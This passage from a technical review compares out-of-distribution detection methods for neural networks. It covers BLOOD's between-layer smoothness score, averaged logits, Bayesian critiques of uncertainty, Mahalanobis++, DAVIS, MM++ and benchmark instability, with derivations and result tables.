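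The better of the two variance detectors beat Mahalanobis distance in every column. It beat the maximum softmax probability only for Barlow Twins with the projector, where it also tied with entropy. Both of these label-based scores did better in the other three columns. Janiak and colleagues' claim that their method outperforms label-based detectors therefore holds only in some cases.

The better variance detector also depends on the training method. SigmaMean did better with VICReg and SigmaStd with Barlow Twins, so a user without OOD examples would struggle to choose between them. With the projector version of Barlow Twins, the wrong choice lowered the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.691.

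Predicting a variance for the main embedding also made the embedding less useful for other tasks. In a separate test on ImageNet, Janiak and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen embedding. Its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 45.4% with VICReg and from 49.5% to 45.1% with Barlow Twins. Predicting the variance in the projector instead lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

### Smoothness between transformer layers

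*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) introduces BLOOD, a detector designed for transformers that someone else has trained. It needs the model's weights but not its training data, which developers often do not release with published models.

Let $h_l$ be the embedding at layer $l$ and $J_l$ the Jacobian of the next layer. The score for this step is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian,

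$$\phi_l=\|J_l\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial (h_{l+1})_i}{\partial (h_l)_j}\right)^2 .$$

This is the total variance that small additive noise at layer $l$ would cause at layer $l+1$, divided by the variance of the noise. Jelenić and colleagues expected training to make the step from each layer to the next less sensitive to noise for ID texts, so they treat a high score as a sign that a text is unfamiliar.

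The embeddings have 768 coordinates, so computing the whole Jacobian takes 768 products of the form $Jv$, one for each column. BLOOD estimates the sum from random vectors $v$ and $w$, whose independent entries have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top Jv)^2\big]=\|J\|_F^2 .$$

To see why, hold $v$ fixed. The average of $(w^\top Jv)^2$ over the random vector $w$ is then $\|Jv\|^2$. Averaging this over $v$ removes the cross terms between different entries of $v$ and leaves the sum of the squared entries of $J$. For example, if $J$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 4, and the entries of $v$ and $w$ are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, then $(w^\top Jv)^2$ is 49 or 1 with equal probability. The average is 25, which equals $3^2+4^2$.

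Jelenić and colleagues used 50 pairs of Gaussian vectors, so each step takes 50 products instead of 768. The estimate has a relative standard error of 20% to 40%, closest to 20% when the layer stretches many directions by similar amounts. They note that using $\|Jv\|^2$ directly, without $w$, never increases the variance. It would reduce the error to 20% or less with the same number of products.

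One version of BLOOD averages the scores over all layers, and the other uses only the last step. The random vectors are only a computational shortcut, since the score itself has no randomness.

### BLOOD on text

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight classification tasks. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied text collection. The table compares the last-step version of BLOOD with the best of six other methods that also need no training data. These six include maximum softmax probability, the entropy from 30 dropout passes, and an energy score computed from the logits.

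| ID task | RoBERTa, BLOOD | RoBERTa, best rival | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | ELECTRA, BLOOD | ELECTRA, best rival | ELECTRA, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.738 | 0.789 |
| Subjectivity | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.935 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
| News topics | 0.620 | 0.776 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.861 |
| Question types | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
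| Patents | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.846 | 0.983 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.932 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.955 |
| Film genres | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.906 | 0.804 | 0.930 |
| Newsgroups | 0.720 | 0.827 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.891 |

BLOOD beat the best rival in 10 of the 16 comparisons, 7 of them with ELECTRA. This is a demanding test, because the best rival varies between comparisons and a user would not know in advance which one to choose. But some of BLOOD's leads are small relative to the variation between training runs. On film review sentiment with RoBERTa, it led by 0.011 in AUROC, while its own AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.097 over five runs.

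Mahalanobis distance performed best in every test except the one on question types with ELECTRA. It requires training data, so BLOOD is still useful when only the finished model is available. When the training data is available too, Mahalanobis distance is probably the better choice.

The same experiments isolate the effect of dropout better than most comparisons do, because Jelenić and colleagues measured the entropy of the output both with and without it. Using 30 dropout passes raised the AUROC in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but only by 0.005 on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.034 to a gain of 0.038. One ordinary pass therefore already provided most of the useful information in the averaged output.

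### Why BLOOD works better on complex tasks

BLOOD tended to help most on tasks that were difficult to learn. To test this, Jelenić and colleagues reduced three of the datasets to two classes each. On patents, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 0.786 to 0.932. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa. On film genres, however, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.914.

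They attribute this to how fine-tuning changes the embeddings. On simple tasks, fine-tuning usually moved the embeddings of ID texts more than those of OOD texts, so it could make the model smoother around ID texts while changing it little elsewhere. On complex tasks with RoBERTa, it moved both groups by similar amounts, and on Amazon reviews the steps between layers became less smooth for OOD texts. This widens the gap that BLOOD measures. The output-based scores may do worse on these tasks because familiar but ambiguous texts also have high uncertainty.

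How the OOD texts differ from the training texts also matters. In one near-OOD test, the models learned half of the newsgroup topics and the OOD texts came from the other half. With RoBERTa, BLOOD had an AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.695 for entropy and 0.720 for Mahalanobis distance. In another test, the models learned sentiment from film reviews and the OOD texts were Yelp reviews, so the task was the same but the subject and style differed. BLOOD scored 0.627 with RoBERTa and 0.594 with ELECTRA, ahead of every other detector. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.543 and 0.430, respectively.

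The Yelp result also shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting wrong answers. RoBERTa classified the Yelp reviews better than the film reviews it had trained on (F1 of 94.1 versus 87.7). Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the Yelp reviews, which were longer, contained more clues. Low confidence was therefore a poor sign of unfamiliarity. A detector that flagged every Yelp review would catch all the OOD texts, but nearly all its warnings would be about reviews the model classified correctly. A language model can also give a false answer to an ordinary question, so testing how well a score finds false answers does not provide evidence about OOD detection.

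### BLOOD on images

BLOOD's last-step version also worked on a vision transformer. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it had a higher AUROC than the other scores on both house numbers (0.891) and photographs of bean plants (0.965). With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the energy score did better on both.

The same version failed on two convolutional networks, ResNet34 and ResNet50, where six of its eight AUROCs were within 0.005 of chance. With CIFAR-10 and bean plants, the detector's AUROC on ResNet34 was 0.142, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than ordinary ones. Averaging over all layers worked much better, with AUROCs between 0.784 and 0.871 across the eight tests.

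Jelenić and colleagues point out that they trained the convolutional networks from scratch, so more of the learning happened in earlier layers. A simpler possible cause of the results near 0.5 is that the last step is nearly linear, which would make its Jacobian almost the same for every image and the score mostly estimation noise. This would not explain the result of 0.142. Whatever the cause, the layer that works best in a transformer may not work in another kind of network.

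### Averaged logits from small training sets

A detector can average the logits of sampled networks instead of measuring how much their outputs differ. Raina and Schmah compared the two approaches when training data were scarce. To compute the averaged maximum logit, they averaged each class's logit over 500 sampled networks and took the largest average. A low value indicates an OOD input. The table shows AUROCs with MNIST digits as the ID data.

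| OOD dataset | 500 digits, mutual information | 500 digits, averaged logit | 1,000 digits, mutual information | 1,000 digits, averaged logit | 5,000 digits, mutual information | 5,000 digits, averaged logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.816 | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.982 |
| Omniglot | 0.939 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.951 | 0.945 |
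| notMNIST | 0.852 | 0.794 | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.929 |

The averaged logit did better on clothing and Omniglot characters, and had the higher average at every training size. Mutual information did slightly better on Japanese characters throughout, and clearly better on notMNIST letters with 500 or 1,000 training digits. With OOD as the positive class and 500 training digits, FPR95 on the letters was 40% for mutual information and 69% for the averaged logit.

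Only some scores computed from averaged logits have this advantage. A plain nearest-neighbour distance did worse than mutual information in 11 of the 12 digit comparisons. A score that added distances to the nearest neighbours within each class beat mutual information in 10 of the 12.

The averaged maximum logit still reflects disagreement indirectly. If two networks both give the logits (10, 0), the score is 10. If one gives (10, 0) and the other (0, 10), the averages are (5, 5), so the score is 5. But the score also depends on the size of the logits. Two networks that give (30, 0) and (0, 30) disagree completely, which mutual information would detect, yet their score is 15. The input therefore looks more familiar than one for which both networks give (10, 0).

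The averaged maximum logit also detected OOD inputs much better than the maximum logit of an ordinary network on digits. With 500 training digits and clothing as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.917 with averaging and 0.530 for the ordinary network. Part of this difference may come from training, because the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary one only 84.2%. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The mean AUROC there was 0.926 with averaging and 0.907 for the ordinary network.

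Raina and Schmah found that averaged logits can be more useful than mutual information. They did not test the spread of embeddings, so their results do not show how either measure compares with the angles or distances between hidden vectors.

### Random depth and other tests on larger models

Another way to randomise a network is to skip whole layers. Many networks contain residual blocks, which add their output to their input, so skipping a block passes its input on unchanged. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) skips blocks at random in repeated passes at test time. The experiments used object detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on six shifted image sets called COCO-O.

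On the set of tattoos, one of the most severe shifts, detection accuracy fell by about 76% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for RT-DETRx. The entropy of Faster R-CNN's predictions nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. Predictions from RT-DETRx and another detector, YOLOv8x, were only slightly more uncertain on shifted images. Skipping blocks performed about as well as dropout.

This suggests that the choice of network can matter more than which of these two kinds of randomness is used. But the figures are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show how well the score separates individual images. They also measure the entropy of the predictions, not the spread of hidden embeddings.

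BLOOD is a closer test of noise in the hidden layers of a trained model, because each random vector $v$ acts as a tiny disturbance to an embedding. Other recent methods use different signals from those layers. *EOOD* (2025) measures conditional entropy within blocks of the network as an indicator of information flow. In a WideResNet-28 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, some blocks gave clearly different entropies for ID images and TinyImageNet images. *Mysteries of the Deep* uses an entropy-based criterion to choose which layers of a pretrained model to combine, without further training.

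## Tests against stronger baselines, larger models and attackers

The usual argument for dropout spread rests on the Bayesian idea that networks which all fit the training data should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning showed in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) that this can fail even when the Bayesian calculation is exact. Recent detectors also get good results from hidden layers and normalised embeddings without random passes, so randomness may explain less of Nguyen and colleagues' gains than it seems to.

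### Exact Bayesian uncertainty

D'Angelo and Henning begin by imagining a model for which only two functions, $g$ and $h$, are possible before training, and these differ at every input. Once the training data rule out $h$, the model has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, even those unlike the training data, so its uncertainty is useless for OOD detection.

A neural network can represent far more than two functions. Whether the functions that remain after training disagree away from the data depends on which ones the prior made plausible beforehand. D'Angelo and Henning studied this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to avoid crude approximations such as dropout. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A Bayesian neural network with suitable priors becomes a Gaussian process in the limit of infinitely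 wide layers, where regression has an exact solution.

After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the data and on $x$. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is the amount by which the data reduce it. With the widely used RBF kernel, $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, the first term is always 1 and the sum fades to zero far from the data. For example, after one noise-free observation at $x=0$, with $\ell=1$, the variance is $1-e^{-x^2}$. This is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at $x=1$ and almost exactly 1 at $x=3$, which is what a detector needs.

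The kernel of a ReLU network is different. With one hidden layer, the uncertainty before training is

$$k(x,x)=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2\|x\|^2}{d}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ set the prior variances of the biases and weights, and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. It grows with the norm of the input, whether or not the input is familiar. D'Angelo and Henning also found no clear relationship between this kernel and the distance between inputs, so the reasoning that justifies the RBF kernel does not apply.

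The norm can be misleading even in a linear model. Suppose $f(x)=wx$, the prior for $w$ is a standard normal distribution, and the only observation is at $x=1$ with a noise variance of 0.01. The variance of $f(x)$ is then $0.0099x^2$. It is 0.0099 at the training input but only 0.0001 at $x=0.1$, so the uncertainty is lower at an input that was not in the training data.

D'Angelo and Henning compared the kernels on points drawn from two Gaussian clusters. The uncertainty followed the clusters closely with the RBF kernel, and less closely with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. They found similar patterns in networks of finite width trained using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that usually approximates the posterior much better than dropout. Replacing ReLU with cosine activations largely restored the behaviour of the RBF kernel. Changing the architecture can therefore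 fix the problem in low dimensions, but these experiments do not show that this would work for photographs or text.

The prior on the weights matters too. In a one-dimensional regression, the same network fit the data well under two different priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) also stresses the effect of the prior.

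D'Angelo and Henning divided the MNIST digits into five pairs, trained on 1,000 images per pair and used exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network. Uncertainty was much higher for the most uncertain test digit than for the least uncertain picture of clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the two groups overlap, but it does not measure how well uncertainty separates them overall.

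Better generalisation can even make detection harder. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data using a periodic prior and a prior based on the RBF kernel. The periodic prior gave about half the average test error (0.014 compared with 0.029), but it also made the model confident outside the training range, because it implies that the pattern continues there. Someone who wants accurate predictions would probably choose this prior, even though its uncertainty is no use for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

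Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about the amount of data in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. As a Bayesian classifier is trained on more familiar examples, the uncertainty in its weights shrinks, so its sampled networks disagree less. With unlimited data they would not disagree at all, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the researchers added training images, detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary final layer.

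This argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight that matters. If a feature is inactive in every training example, the data provide no evidence about its weight, which stays as uncertain as under the prior. An unfamiliar input that activates the feature could still cause disagreement. The argument also doesn't directly apply to dropout, because its scatter may not shrink with more data.

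A feature can help detection even if it does not come from a valid posterior. Nguyen and colleagues' main detectors learned from labelled examples how spread relates to unfamiliarity, so the relationship only has to be consistent enough to learn. The Bayesian critique removes a theoretical reason to expect this relationship to hold on new kinds of data, but it does not contradict the improvements Nguyen and colleagues measured. Also, D'Angelo and Henning studied disagreement between outputs rather than the angles between hidden embeddings.

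### Removing the norm without dropout

Nguyen and colleagues chose cosine distance because differences in norm can hide differences in direction. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a similar problem in a detector that uses a single ordinary pass. The standard Mahalanobis detector computes the average embedding of each class and one covariance matrix for all the classes, then scores an input by its distance from the nearest average. This amounts to assuming that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. In high dimensions, the embeddings in such a cloud should have nearly equal norms, close to

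$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu_c\|^2},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the class average and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

Müller and Hein tested this on SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Its norms varied much more than the formula predicts, both between and within classes. Images with large norms tended to look unusual and those with small norms familiar, regardless of where the images came from.

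Suppose two classes have averages (2, 0) and (0, 10), and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 2. A familiar embedding of (0, 20) points exactly towards the second class but lies 5 standard deviations from its average. An unfamiliar embedding of (1, −1) points 45° away from the nearest class but lies only 0.7 standard deviations from the first average. The detector would flag the familiar embedding and accept the unfamiliar one.

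Many OOD images had small norms in SwinV2-B. With this model, the detector missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. It missed only 31.3% with a version of the ViT-B/16 transformer whose norms varied roughly as the Gaussian assumption predicts. The same problem helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often miss plain black images, which tend to produce small activations.

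The remedy is to divide every embedding by its norm before computing the averages and the covariance matrix. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models. With ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, the normalised detector missed 18.4% of the NINCO images, the best result known at the time.

They also measured how much the variances of individual classes deviated from the shared covariance matrix. Normalisation reduced the deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B but left it at 0.05 for the ViT-B/16 model. This supports their explanation, because normalisation made the class variances more alike in SwinV2-B, where they had differed more.

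Mahalanobis++ also outperformed detectors based on cosine distance alone, which suggests that accounting for how much the training embeddings vary in each direction helps, as does removing the norm. Dropout spread is calculated without reference to the training embeddings, although a trained detector can learn which amounts of spread are normal.

### Variation within one pass

*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) used a kind of spread that needs no random sampling. Many image networks reduce each of their final feature maps to its mean before classification, which discards information about how the activations vary across the image. For example, maps with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both have a mean of 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.73.

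DAVIS replaces the mean $\mu$ of each map with either its maximum or

$$\mu+\gamma\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across positions and $\gamma$ is a constant that the user chooses. Each map still produces one number, so the new embedding fits the network's original final layer and most existing detectors. The table shows results for the Swin-B transformer, averaged over five far-OOD datasets for ImageNet. ID is the positive class for FPR95.

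| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| KNN with ordinary embeddings | 69.1% | 0.870 |
| GEN, the rival with the lowest FPR95 | 49.6% | 0.869 |
| KNN with DAVIS, maximum | 66.7% | 0.855 |
| KNN with DAVIS, mean and standard deviation | 37.2% | 0.916 |

Adding the standard deviation almost halved KNN's error rate, while adding the maximum barely helped. With the standard deviation, the error rate fell from 54.5% to 17.7% on photographs of textures, but only from 82.4% to 59.2% on SUN, a set of scene photographs.

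The 25% reduction that Hassan and colleagues report over GEN is relative and equals 12 percentage points. On near-OOD images, the relative reductions from the best previous method were 26% for Swin-B, 12% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and under 3% for ResNet-50. These figures somewhat favour DAVIS because they come from its best combination with an existing detector, which was KNN for the first two networks and SCALE for ResNet-50.

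There is a direct connection between DAVIS and dropout. Suppose dropout keeps each position in a map of $n$ activations with probability $p$, and the network then averages the map. The variance of that average across passes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2\big).$$

With $p=0.5$, the spread is 0.0625 for the first map in the example and 0.25 for the second. Repeated passes would only estimate a combination of the mean and standard deviation that one ordinary pass gives exactly. The formula no longer holds once the noise goes through nonlinear layers, so hidden-layer spread could still carry information that DAVIS lacks.

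### Combining normalised layers

*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) extends Mahalanobis++ to several layers. Its detector scales the embedding from each selected layer to length 1, joins the embeddings end to end and computes one Mahalanobis distance for the result. This lets it detect unusual combinations of features across layers, which adding up separate scores for the layers could miss. For example, if a feature in one layer nearly always accompanies another feature in a later layer, an input with only the first is unusual, even if each layer looks normal by itself.

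To choose the layers, MM++ looks for places where the network sharply compresses the training data. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variances of a layer's embeddings along their principal components, after subtracting the class averages and rescaling so that the variances sum to 1. The layer's entropy per coordinate is

$$\rho=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i,$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. If a layer has four equal variances, $\rho$ is 0.35. If the next layer has variances of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, $\rho$ falls to 0.04. MM++ always uses the penultimate layer and adds the layers with the largest falls.

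This entropy describes the whole training set, whereas Arnez and colleagues computed an entropy for each input from its random passes. MM++ needs neither random passes nor OOD examples, and its only setting is the number of layers.

Joining layers can produce thousands of coordinates, which makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. MM++ uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that moves the estimate towards equal variances in all directions by an amount calculated from the training data.

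Hossain and colleagues report strong results with transformers and convolutional networks. They also report that MM++ consistently beat other detectors when the training set had many images of some ImageNet classes and few of others. They tested this on ImageNet-V2, -C, -ES and -R, which contain newly collected, altered or restyled images of familiar classes, so the results do not show that MM++ would also recognise new classes.

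| Method | Information before the final embedding | Removes the norm | Random passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Every layer | Yes | Yes |
| Mahalanobis++ | None | Yes | No |
| DAVIS | Last feature maps | No | No |
| MM++ | Selected layers | Yes | No |

Normalisation and additional activation statistics can thus each improve a detector without randomness. This makes it more important that Nguyen and colleagues did not include a deterministic control, since they added hidden layers, cosine distance and dropout together. But none of these results proves that spread is redundant. Hassan and colleagues, for example, did not include dropout spread among their baselines. A more informative test would add cosine spread to a detector that already uses normalised hidden layers, such as MM++, and check whether detection improves.

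The deterministic methods are more practical for someone with training data but no OOD examples, the case where Nguyen and colleagues' one-class detectors were unreliable. Someone who already runs a dropout network but cannot keep a statistical model of the training data might still prefer to measure spread.

### Larger pretrained models

The choice of detector may matter less when the network produces better embeddings. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested two detectors on frozen models, which they did not train any further. These included the DINOv3 family of image transformers and the Qwen3 family of language models. Both detectors learned only from unlabelled familiar inputs.

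One detector was the Mahalanobis distance from the average of all the training embeddings. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings to estimate how their density $p(z)$ changes from place to place. Its basic statistic is

$$T(z)=\frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s(z))}, \qquad s(z)=\nabla\log p(z).$$

For a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, this equals $\|z\|^2/D$, which is close to 1 for typical embeddings. It is about 4 for an embedding twice as long as usual and 0 for an embedding of all zeros, even though the density is highest there. ReSCOPED flags values that are rare in the training data, so it can catch both.

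The figures in the table are AUROCs. For images, the ID data were 200 ImageNet classes, and the results are averaged over two near-OOD datasets. For text, the ID data were user requests from CLINC150 or film reviews from SST.

| Test and model | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, DINOv3 small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| ImageNet-200, DINOv3 base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet-200, DINOv3 large | 0.887 | 0.882 |
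| CLINC150, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CLINC150, Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| SST, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| SST, Qwen3-4B | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the detectors fell from 0.093 to 0.037 and then 0.005. Neither detector came close to a perfect score, so the gap did not shrink just because the test was easy. On film reviews, the gap fell from 0.175 to 0.002. However, newer and larger models were not always better. On the film reviews, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.951 with Qwen3-4B but 0.965 with BERT, an older and smaller language model.

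These results are only indirect evidence about spread. Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED both describe where the training embeddings lie, while dropout spread measures how an embedding changes when dropout removes units from the network. Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that other families of detectors may not converge in the same way. Two detectors with equal AUROCs can also make different mistakes, in which case combining them could help. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, added spread to other features.

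A better baseline leaves less room for improvement. With the large DINOv3 model and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.970, so no extra feature could add more than 0.030. On ImageNet-200, an extra feature could still add up to 0.113. A test of spread on these models would also have to work without training them with dropout, which a user who receives a frozen model cannot do.

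### Unstable rankings and faulty test sets

When one detector beats another by a small margin, the lead often depends on how the network happened to train. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. The classifier's accuracy was stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, but many of the OOD results were unstable.

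| Detector | House numbers, mean AUROC | Highest minus lowest | CIFAR-100, mean AUROC | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.768 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.241 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.783 | 0.230 | 0.639 | 0.215 |
| Maximum logit | 0.844 | 0.048 | 0.877 | 0.013 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.858 | 0.033 | 0.859 | 0.013 |

On house numbers, KNN was the best of seven detectors with some seeds and the worst with others. Its standard deviation was 0.149, so even an average over ten runs would have a standard error of 0.047. Szyc and colleagues show in their supplement that other performance measures also varied widely. Some rankings were stable, though, such as on CIFAR-100 images, where the energy score came first and the maximum logit second in all ten runs.

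Data augmentation, which alters training images to make a classifier more robust, had an equally large effect. When Szyc and colleagues trained the network with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.513 on house numbers. With random cropping and padding, it reached 0.933. Small differences between public versions of ResNet also moved the maximum logit's AUROC between 0.701 and 0.890. Drawing a different sample of OOD images from the same dataset changed most results by only about 0.01.

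In a test on text, a score based on outputs was less stable than one based on embeddings, the opposite of what the ResNet results might suggest. Szyc and colleagues trained BERT eight times on three news topics and used a fourth topic as the OOD data. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability varied by 0.357 between seeds, compared with 0.083 for Mahalanobis distance.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between separately trained classifiers, so their small average gain on digits could depend on the particular network. Comparing detectors with and without spread on the same network removes some of this variation. For example, if the baseline scores 0.90 on one network and 0.80 on another, spread could still add 0.02 to both. To check this, they would need to retrain the classifier several times and measure the gain each time. Szyc and colleagues recommend repeated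 training runs and confidence intervals for the same reason, but note that retraining large models takes a lot of computation.

Faults in the test data can also distort a comparison. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found severe problems in most of the OOD datasets used with ImageNet. In some, more than half of the images contained objects from classes the network was trained on. If half of a dataset's supposed OOD images are indistinguishable from familiar ones, a detector that perfectly recognises the other half has an AUROC of only 0.75. A detector could then score higher by flagging mislabelled images for irrelevant reasons.

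### Whether classifiers have the information that detectors need

Li and colleagues make a broader criticism than those about unstable rankings. They see feature collapse as a basic limit on classifier-based detectors, one that a better score cannot remove. They trained a ResNet18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as OOD inputs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

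Li and colleagues estimated the limits of ImageNet embeddings by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD examples. It could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers may contain information that the penultimate layer has lost. Hidden-layer spread could in principle use that information, but they did not test it.

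Irrelevant information in the embeddings caused additional errors. Using OOD examples to choose the most useful principal components raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But components chosen for new object classes made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. This is a concern for any detector trained on labelled OOD examples. Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed it by testing on OOD datasets or languages not used in training. Spread still helped, but their tasks were much easier.

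Output scores fail differently. An ordinary ImageNet photograph may show several objects, so the network can be uncertain about the label even though the image is familiar. Output scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and several datasets, they missed more than 60% of OOD images on average when they accepted 95% of familiar ones.

A possible reply is that a detector can combine embeddings with outputs, as Nguyen and colleagues' detector does. Li and colleagues tested a simple combination of Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability, which helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on two other datasets. Both scores fail when the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, because the outputs are computed from those embeddings.

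Better pretraining is a more promising reply to Li and colleagues' argument, which applies most strongly to networks trained only to separate a few classes. A model trained on more varied data is more likely to learn the differences that a detector needs. Li and colleagues agree that such training generally helps, but find that the error from overlapping embeddings falls slowly as models grow. Barkley and colleagues' AUROC of 0.887 on near-OOD images suggests that a detector can be useful without solving the general problem. Whether that is good enough depends on the inputs the detector will receive and the harm that missing one would cause.

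Good results on accidental OOD inputs also do not show that a detector can resist an attacker who knows how it works and chooses inputs to evade it.
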